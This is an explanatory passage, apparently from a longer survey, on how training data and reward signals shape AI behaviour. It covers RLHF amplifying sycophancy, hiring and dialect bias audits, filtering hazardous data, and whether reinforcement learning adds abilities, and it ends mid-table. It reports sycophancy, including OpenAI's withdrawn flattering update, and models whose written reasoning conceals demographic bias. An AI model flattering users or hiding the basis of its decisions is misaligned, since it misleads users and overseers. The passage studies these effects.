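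Some later facts also leaked into the training data. One version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, and the largest version reproduces some details of the Second World War. TypewriterLM produced information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to library records that date a journal by the year its first volume appeared, so volumes from the 1960s passed the filter as old text. Such leaks were rare, with at most 0.9% of later events recalled even under a lenient standard.

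Talkie can do a little outside the period its training data cover. Levine and colleagues showed it some short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were either simple one-liners or small changes to the examples, and a model trained on the web did far better.

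Levine and colleagues built that web-trained model with the same design and amount of computation as Talkie. Talkie scored lower on general tests, but removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic. Part of the remaining gap may come from poor transcription. In a separate experiment, training on old books transcribed by conventional software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same books. Newer transcription models make fewer errors, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which the training data are meant to exclude.

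Training a model on old text does not ensure that it can write like someone from a particular decade. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 866 questions drawn from English texts of 1831–1930. The base model of talkie did best when models were scored on the probability they gave to authentic answers, but modern commercial models were far ahead when the models wrote their own. On the writing tasks, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and talkie's conversational version 32.9, on a scale where an authentic answer averages 90. Even the strong models tended towards caricature, overusing "thee" and "thou" and making women exaggeratedly pious.

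The two measurements suit different purposes. If a model assigns high probability to authentic answers, that suggests it reflects how people of the period wrote, which matters to a researcher studying them. A convincing answer shows only that the model can produce one suitable passage, and knowledge of later history may help it do so.

Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training text. People whose writing no library collected hardly appear in it, so the model is not a representative sample of the people alive when those books were written. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns against treating a historical model as a person from the past, because the surviving record contains little evidence of everyday speech or marginalised groups.

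Post-training can also add modern traits to a model pretrained on old text. To teach talkie to follow instructions, Levine and colleagues had a modern language model rate its answers. After this training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in the style of internet list articles, although nothing in its pretraining text should have taught it that style.

### How ratings become behaviour

Most developers began by asking human raters to compare answers. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that politely corrects it. Developers fit a *reward model* to many such comparisons. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer one to the other. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

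In the standard form of this method, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by 1.5 raised to a power *k*, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the model originally gave both answers equally often, then:

- with *k* = 1, it agrees 60% of the time, matching the raters;
- with *k* = 5, it agrees 88% of the time;
- with *k* = 10, it agrees 98% of the time.

Next-word prediction would have reproduced the 60%. Strong training on a reward instead pushes the model towards always giving the preferred answer, much as scoring on accuracy favours always giving the most common label.

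*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this amplification in general. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong, and RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The paper shows that, to a first approximation, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than other answers. Such reward gaps were common in its experiments and caused a drift in every configuration tested. The proposed remedy subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop the increase.

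The evidence that raters favour agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), which analysed comparisons that the company Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. The study labelled the answers by features such as truthfulness and estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, so an accurate answer could still beat a flattering one.

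In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that unintentionally made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

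*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found a more limited effect. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The difference was often largest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate. A reward model that does not distinguish those cases from others could still learn to reward agreement in general. Training could also amplify a small difference in the ratings, so these results are compatible with the strong flattery in OpenAI's update.

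### Hiring audits

Audits of hiring decisions show how text and later training can have opposing effects on a model. Most are correspondence experiments that change the name on a CV. They test general-purpose models not trained on an employer's records, whereas Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool learned from one company's past CVs.

Some studies find familiar prejudices in language models. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used three text-embedding models to rank CVs by their similarity to a job description, with over 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of tests and women's names in only 11.1%.

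Conversational models have given different results. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for 70 occupations. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped, so differences between the CVs could not favour either sex overall. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They also tended to choose the candidate listed first in the prompt.

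In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview a job candidate. The models showed little bias when given a simple prompt that warned against discrimination. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between demographic groups. Every significant bias favoured Black candidates over White candidates or women over men. Models could also infer race from a candidate's college, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

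In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned characteristics. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change the probability of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

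These audits used different models, tasks and prompts, so they do not establish which group language models favour overall. They do show that a model's bias can differ from the dominant pattern in its training text. Suppose that, after pretraining, a model would choose a man over an equally qualified woman with odds of 3 to 2. If post-training multiplied the woman's odds by 1.5, the two would be equally likely to be chosen, and if it doubled her odds, the model would choose her 57% of the time. Training on ratings that penalise sexist answers tends to move the model away from the old pattern, but unless developers measure hiring decisions directly, the ratings do not ensure that the correction stops at equality.

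This explanation is plausible but unproven. The training text also contains arguments for hiring more women and minorities, and a company's description of its culture may prompt the model to apply them. Auditing the same model before and after post-training would help separate these causes.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Training on human ratings can correct only what the raters see. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, gave models matching statements in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the speaker. The associations with African American English included "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid", and were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in surveys since the 1930s.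 When the prompt mentioned Black people directly, the newer models' associations were much more positive.

Speakers' dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English. In imagined trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. In imagined murder cases, they chose a death sentence for 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively.

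Training with human feedback reduced the openly expressed prejudice but not the prejudice against the dialect. This is probably because raters can easily see that an insulting description of Black people is unacceptable, but are unlikely to compare a model's responses to the same statement in two dialects. The ratings then contain few examples that penalize treating the speakers differently, so the associations learned from the text remain.

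Models do not always show the old prejudice when race is indicated only indirectly. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, models inferred race from candidates' colleges and still favoured Black candidates. Dialect may affect models differently from college because people also hold prejudices about the way of speaking itself, and these appear in the training text alongside prejudices about race.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared seven regional dialects with standard German. Every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits and made decisions that reflected this bias. The models showed more bias when told that someone spoke a dialect than when given a sample of the dialect, the reverse of the American result. This may be because developers focused much less on open prejudice against Bavarians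 than on open racism during post-training.

### Leaving data out on purpose

Developers can try to prevent a behaviour by removing the relevant text. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. Because nobody can recall such a model once people have copies, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results when the company tested exploiting real software flaws.

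| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept more than four fifths of the improvement over K3.

One reason is probably that hacking relies on ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code, notice where it doesn't do what its programmer intended, write a program that uses the flaw, and debug that program. Examples of legitimate programming teach all these skills, and K3.1 Pro had a great deal of further training on coding, including reinforcement learning.

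The timing may also have mattered. The Kimi announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, and leaving material out of post-training could not remove whatever K3 had already learned about cyberattacks from its pretraining text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology documents that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the removed subject, with no measured loss in unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to restore that knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of related text, the filtering held up far better than safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation.

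Omission worked better here partly because the missing knowledge included specific facts, such as the properties of particular pathogens, that cannot all be worked out from general biology. However, the filtered models could still use the relevant information when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might find what its training left out. Talkie could similarly write simple Python programs when given a few examples in the prompt.

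Filtering is therefore most effective when an ability depends on particular facts, the filter removes them before pretraining, and users cannot easily supply them later. It is less effective for a skill that a model can assemble from other material. The two experiments differ in subject, model size and when the developers removed the data, so they cannot show how much each difference mattered. A direct comparison would require pretraining two otherwise identical models, one with text about cyberattacks and one without, and giving both the same training in ordinary programming.

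## Can a learned system do better than the people it learned from?

A system trained on people's answers can outperform them by leaving out their random mistakes, which vary by person and by day and so do not form a pattern. To avoid the mistakes that people share, the system needs a signal other than their answers, such as the result of a game or a check on a proof.

### Models that beat the judge they copied

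Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using only the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg modelled each psychologist as a weighted sum of the 11 scores, fitted to that psychologist's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

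Goldberg then compared the psychologists' and the models' judgments with the diagnoses, using a correlation that is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect match. The typical psychologist reached 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. Even when Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, the model was more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

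The models won because they were consistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on different days, while a weighted sum always gives the same answer. But a weighted sum also loses any insight that depends on particular combinations of scores. Goldberg's formula for the two effects can be written as

model's advantage = *m*(1 − *R*) − *N*,

where *m* is the model's accuracy, *R* is the correlation between the model's ratings and the psychologist's, and *N* is the accuracy that the psychologist gains from patterns the weighted sum cannot express. With the average values, this is 0.31 × 0.23 − 0.046, or about 0.025, close to the average advantage of 0.028 that Goldberg measured. The psychologists did know something that the models missed, but consistency was worth slightly more.

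Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, which was better than modelling one of them. A model of this average reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency in the ratings, so modelling the average could remove little more, and it still lost some of the psychologists' insight.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared judges with models of judges in five studies, including Goldberg's. Dawes also tried weighted sums whose weights were not learned from the judges. Some had random weights with only the signs chosen in advance, and others weighted every feature equally.

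| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

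The models beat the judges in every study, but random weights did about as well as the models, and equal weights did better. So the models' success depended little on the particular weights they had learned. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing which features matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. An expert who is wrong about the direction of a feature passes that mistake on to the model.

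Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and models of the officers were right 72% of the time. But some of the financial ratios were very unevenly distributed, and when Goldberg rescaled them, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they modeled.

In the fourth study, the outcome was professors' opinions of students, which are also human judgements. The models predicted these opinions better than the admissions committee did, but if the professors were prejudiced, the models' higher correlation with their opinions could partly reflect that prejudice.

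### Why averaging cannot remove a shared bias

Three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single judge. A majority of five such judges is right 83.7% of the time.

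The gain shrinks if the judges share a misconception. Suppose all of them are wrong on the same 20% of cases, and each is right 87.5% of the time on the others, with independent mistakes. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of three is right only 76.6% of the time. Adding more judges who share the misconception cannot raise this above 80%.

Averaging scores has the same limit. If three admissions officers each deduct a point from women's scores, the average will also be a point too low. Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that a model built from several judges will repeat any misconceptions they share.

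Averaging can even make a shared bias more decisive. Suppose a man and a woman are equally qualified, and each officer's scores also contain random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. With one officer, the woman has a 36% chance of scoring higher than the man, because a random error can outweigh the deduction. Her chance falls to 27% with the average of three officers and to about 1 in 5,000 with 100, because averaging reduces the random errors but not the deduction.

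### A chess model trained on weaker players

Language models can average out mistakes without an explicit vote. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters on written records of human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The records contained the moves and the result, but not the players' ratings. The models received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

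The results depended on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it has learned from the games. Near 0, it almost always plays the move with the highest probability. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. These two models surpassed their players only at low temperatures, and the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its players.

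Zhang and colleagues proved that a model that reproduces the experts' moves in their original proportions cannot beat the best expert, because its expected result is the average of theirs. A model that always plays the most common move can do better. If players find the best move 40% of the time and spread the other 60% evenly over ten blunders, each blunder has a probability of only 6%, so the model will play the best move every time. But if 60% of players make the same blunder, the model will always make it too.

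In games played by the model trained on the weakest players, choosing the most probable move instead of sampling raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points. Much of the gain came from a few positions where the chance rose by more than five points, which is consistent with the model avoiding occasional serious blunders. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

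Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to surpass the players it learned from because their games were less varied. The moves did become more uniform as the rating limit rose, but the researchers could measure this only in positions that many games shared, and most positions after the opening occur only once. Alternatively, a model of this size, playing without a board, may be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever games it learns from.

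Lower temperatures also improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, so the effect is not limited to chess. Zhang and colleagues stress that lowering the temperature removes errors, and that the improvement is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts cannot.

### Scoring attempts instead of copying them

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned the board game Go without any human games. An earlier version, AlphaGo, first learned to predict experts' moves, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search procedure used both to look several moves ahead. Training then adjusted the network so that its suggestions better matched the moves the search selected and its estimates better matched who actually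 won. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

The rules of Go determine the winner, so the program's score did not depend on how people play. Developers now use a similar method, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, and the checker gives a score of 1 to each answer with the correct result and 0 to the others. For programming problems, the checker runs the model's code on a set of tests.

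In a common version of this method, training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of the model's answers to that problem. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, they have the same score and the model learns nothing from them. A Go program that plays against itself always has a winning side to learn from, even when it plays at random, but a language model working on a hard problem depends on its earlier training to produce the first correct answer.

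### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

This dependence led researchers to ask whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With enough attempts, it will probably solve even a problem it rarely gets right.

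Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, training raised the success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, but lowered it with 256 attempts.

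Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. For example, a base model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

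Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest problems it solved in one maths collection, and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The base models also gave high probabilities to the trained models' answers. By contrast, a model that learned to copy a stronger model's worked solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had. Copying can therefore extend a model's abilities if the source is better than the model.

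*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with four billion parameters that learned to solve a type of puzzle it had failed in 128 attempts per problem. The puzzles required programs in a language the researchers had invented, so the model could not have seen solutions. Training with a score of 1 for a fully correct program and 0 for anything else failed, as expected. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This alone did not produce complete solutions, but it brought the model close enough to find some. After they switched back to all-or-nothing scoring, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

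The model could learn these puzzles only because someone had designed a score that rewarded partial progress. In experiments with another type of programming problem, trained models could handle harder versions and combinations of familiar skills, but they kept having trouble when a problem needed a different kind of approach.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits much of the evidence on both sides. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵ of the time, or 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 16.8% of the time. The base model would probably fail 128 times in a row, while the trained model would probably succeed within eight attempts. Training has only made existing skills more reliable, yet the model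 can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

Wang and colleagues tested this on invented systems of algebra. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on problems that combined two to five. The models' success rate on these problems closely followed the product of their success rates on the individual steps. Training also made some skills worse, because it maximised the average score, which could rise when gains on some kinds of problem outweighed losses on a few others.

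Other research from 2026 has found evidence for both views:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level maths problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each. Longer training could also add modest improvements in reasoning.
- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model produced, but did not reshape its internal representation of arithmetic errors.
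- *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that had no measurable role early in training and a clear one by the end.

Training may do more for models that can look things up. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used questions that need two searches, such as one to find a film's director and another to find the director's nationality. They trained one copy of a model by reinforcement learning and another to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 problems. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test questions, the original model solved 77, the copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and the one trained to imitate solved 73.

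The gain over the original model is weak evidence because it consists of five newly solved questions and one lost. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The difference between the two training methods is clearer. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the model trained by imitation missed, and missed one that the other solved. If the methods were equally effective, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning produced no net gain on mathematics problems, which were not part of the training.

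Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Training that makes a one-in-a-thousand answer common adds an ability if the word means success within a practical number of attempts, but not if it means any chance of success, however small. By the second definition, short training on problems that the base model sometimes solves seems mostly to sharpen existing skills, and the best evidence that training can add new ones comes from carefully designed scores. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning needs a base model that already covers good answers reasonably well.

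### Results that no person had produced

These experiments used fairly small models and problems with known answers. In October 2026, larger systems solved a problem whose answer nobody knew. The problem was 3-SAT, which is to decide whether a list of conditions can all be true together. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". With *n* variables there are 2^*n* ways to assign true and false, so checking them all soon becomes impossible as *n* grows. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the long-standing conjecture that the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially.

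Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves the conjecture. The notation means that the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as problems get larger. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An OpenAI model independently proved a similar result, and Lean has verified a version with a weaker bound that still disproves the conjecture.

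The advance is theoretical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The model could not have copied this algorithm from its training text, because nobody had written it. It did have much related mathematics to build on, and the paper cites 92 earlier works. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which familiar steps, each done reliably, can combine into a solution that was previously out of reach. Anthropic's statement about how the model found the algorithm does not describe its training, so the result cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed. But it does show that a system that learned from human text can find results that people have not.

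Training text may still have led a model to doubt its own discovery. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes asking an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function connected with prime numbers. The model failed, but it improved a long-standing lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. It doubted this finding at first and needed encouragement to continue. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned from its training how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. If so, it learned about those limits from text describing models weaker than itself.

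### Waymo's crash rate

Driving is one area outside mathematics and games where learned systems can be compared with people. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile driven, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

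Companies must report automated cars' crashes to the federal government, including minor ones that a human driver would never report, while the figures for human drivers came from police records. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that 22% of all crashes involving highly automated vehicles were or might have been reportable. If they excluded too many crashes, they made Waymo look safer than it is. The large difference in rear-end collisions suggests a real advantage, but the exact size of the difference depends on these decisions.

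The result does not show that a car can become this safe by copying drivers alone. Waymo's researchers have combined imitation with rewards. Waymo also developed ChauffeurNet, the system trained on disturbed trajectories, and penalised collisions directly in its training. This research does not establish exactly how Waymo trains the cars now on the road.

The cars also have physical advantages over drivers. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar and cameras cover all directions at once. The cars use detailed maps and operate only in areas Waymo has chosen. A computer does not get drunk, look at a phone or fall asleep, so even an exact copy of a sober, attentive driver would have fewer crashes than the average person. The study measured crashes but not their causes, so its results don't show how much of the 68% is due to training, sensors or constant attention.

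### Who chooses the score?

AlphaGo Zero could surpass human players because the rules of Go decide who wins. A proof checker likewise accepts or rejects a proof regardless of whether mathematicians expected it. Few tasks have such a clear standard, so someone usually has to decide what to measure. In the reward-trained driving experiment, the researchers' formula gave little weight to comfort, and the adjusted paths became less comfortable. The algorithm in the New York bail study could improve on judges because it learned from whether defendants returned to court, not from the judges' decisions.

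Reinforcement learning has the same limit as imitation if the score comes from past decisions. Suppose a medical school trains an admissions system by scoring each choice with the points its old panel would have given the applicant, and the panel deducts one point from women. A woman who deserves 14 points then gets 13, while a man who deserves 13.5 gets 13.5. The system earns a higher score by choosing the man, and further training makes it choose him more consistently.

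## What can be done about a biased or incomplete record?

A lender's file shows that 50% of male borrowers repaid their loans on time, but only 30% of female borrowers did. The gap may come from false records. If women repaid as reliably as men, but clerks marked 40% of the women who paid on time as late, the file would show these figures, because 60% of 50% is 30%. The gap may also be real and result from past injustice, for example if employers underpaid the women, leaving them less able to keep up with instalments. Or it may be real but not result from injustice, perhaps because the women took out larger loans.

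The repayment figures look the same in all three cases, so correcting the gap requires information or an assumption from outside the file.

### Two assumptions about a record

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision should depend on from the features an institution can record. For example, a college may want students with perseverance, but it has only applicants' scores on a self-report questionnaire.

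People can make two opposed assumptions about how the record relates to the qualities it is meant to measure. Under "what you see is what you get", the record is accurate enough that people with similar records really are similar. Under "we're all equal", the groups have almost the same distribution of the underlying qualities, so any large gap in the record comes from the way the record was produced. People hold the second assumption for two different reasons, though the mathematics is the same for both. Some believe it is factually true. Others accept that the groups currently differ, but attribute the difference to circumstances outside anyone's control, such as a poor local school, and think the decision should disregard it.

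If the record is accurate, a fair rule treats applicants with similar records similarly, and forcing equal results for each group would be unfair to some applicants. If the groups are actually alike despite differences in their records, a fair rule gives both groups the same spread of decisions, and trusting the record would pass on its distortions. Friedler and colleagues show that neither rule is guaranteed to be fair under the other assumption.

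A gap between groups in the record may be partly real and partly an error. Suppose one group is 2 points ahead on the quality that matters, but a flawed test shows it 5 points ahead. Trusting the test gives that group an undeserved advantage of 3 points, and removing the whole gap puts it at a disadvantage of 2. The right adjustment is 3 points, but nobody can work that out from the test scores alone.

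The purpose of the decision also matters. An exam may accurately measure what applicants know at 18. That suits a college looking for the best-prepared students, but it may be a poor guide for one that wants to find talent regardless of schooling.

### The same correction can help or harm

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, includes simulations, first published with colleagues in 2023, that show how much depends on the cause of a gap. The researchers generated 100,000 artificial people at a time, so they knew everyone's true outcome. They added one kind of bias, trained a system on the result and tried several corrections, such as requiring equal acceptance rates for the two groups or hiding group membership from the system.

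| Cause of the gap | Equal acceptance rates | Hiding group membership |
|---|---|---|
| The label understates one group's true outcomes | Removes the bias | Removes the bias |
| Past injustice has lowered one group's true outcomes directly | Lowers accuracy | Equalises acceptance rates |
| Past injustice has lowered a relevant feature, such as skills | Lowers accuracy | Has no effect |
| A feature understates one group's true qualities | Unnecessary | Lowers accuracy and creates a gap |

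Hiding applicants' sex from a system can make it underrate women. Suppose a lender measures job stability by days worked in the past three years, which understates the stability of women who took maternity leave. If the repayment labels are accurate, a system that is given each applicant's sex can learn that 600 days is a better sign of repayment for a woman than for a man. A system without that information can't make this adjustment.

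Corrections that relied on the labels mostly failed when the labels were wrong. A developer could equalise the two groups' error rates, measured against the recorded labels, and conclude that the system was fair, although it was still unfair when measured against the true outcomes.

Equal acceptance rates succeed in the first row partly because the bias the researchers added lowered the underlying score of everyone in the group by the same amount. Baumann notes that the correction would work less well if the error varied with people's other characteristics.

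### Collecting better labels

Sometimes a developer can supply what the record lacks. Pomerleau calculated how the road would look from positions the driver had never been in, and researchers studying the health-cost algorithm could replace costs with diagnoses already on file. Redacting CVs or scoring them with a rubric, by contrast, changes the features but leaves biased labels unchanged.

The lender in the opening example could check a sample of its loans against bank statements. Suppose the sample includes 100 women who paid on time according to their bank, and 40 of them are listed in the file as late. The true error rate among women who paid on time is then probably between 30% and 50%.

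*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) describes a way to use an estimate of the bias in the record during training. The system predicts the true label, and a fixed formula converts this prediction into the label the biased process would record. Training compares the converted prediction with the file. For example, if a woman has an 80% chance of paying on time, and clerks record 40% of women who pay on time as late but make no other errors, the chance that the file shows her as on time is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. A system trained on many similar women can therefore match the 48% in the file by predicting 80%.

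The error rate has to come from outside the biased file. A true rate of 48% with no clerical errors would fit the file just as well, so a system could not learn both numbers from the file alone. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest estimating the error rate from background knowledge or a small set of cases with both biased and unbiased labels. In their simulations, a slightly wrong estimate did little harm.

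Another simulation used groups that really differed and added biased labels. The standard corrections tested wrongly forced the gap between the groups to zero. The new method, given the correct error rate, removed only the part of the gap that came from the labels.

Adriaensen and colleagues tested their correction method on real human judgements from an earlier study. Annotators in that study had guessed from the records of 856 students whether each had passed an exam, after the researchers primed them in a way that biased their guesses against male students. When trained on these guesses, systems using Adriaensen and colleagues' method predicted the actual exam results better than systems using the other corrections. The other corrections seemed better when the systems were tested against the biased guesses instead, so a developer without the exam results would have chosen the wrong method.

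Replacing faulty labels with corrected ones can help more than estimating the errors in the original labels. One collection of celebrity photographs has labels for whether each person's mouth is slightly open, and other researchers had corrected the many mistakes in them. Training on the corrected labels improved the *F1 score*, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by 10.18% over training on the originals. Estimating the errors instead achieved only part of this improvement.

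New labels help only if the people or instruments that produce them do not repeat the old bias. Anyone can relabel a photograph by looking at it again, but a second admissions panel may share the first panel's prejudices, and no new label can show what a rejected student would have achieved.

### Giving some examples more weight

*Reweighting* leaves the labels unchanged but makes some examples count more than others in training. Suppose the lender's file covers 300 men and 100 women, and half the applicants in each group are strong and half are weak. In reality, 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones pay on time, whatever their sex. The clerks recorded the men's payments correctly but marked 40% of the women who paid on time as late.

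| Women's applications | Really on time | Recorded as on time | Recorded as late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 strong | 40 | 24 | 26 |
| 50 weak | 10 | 6 | 44 |

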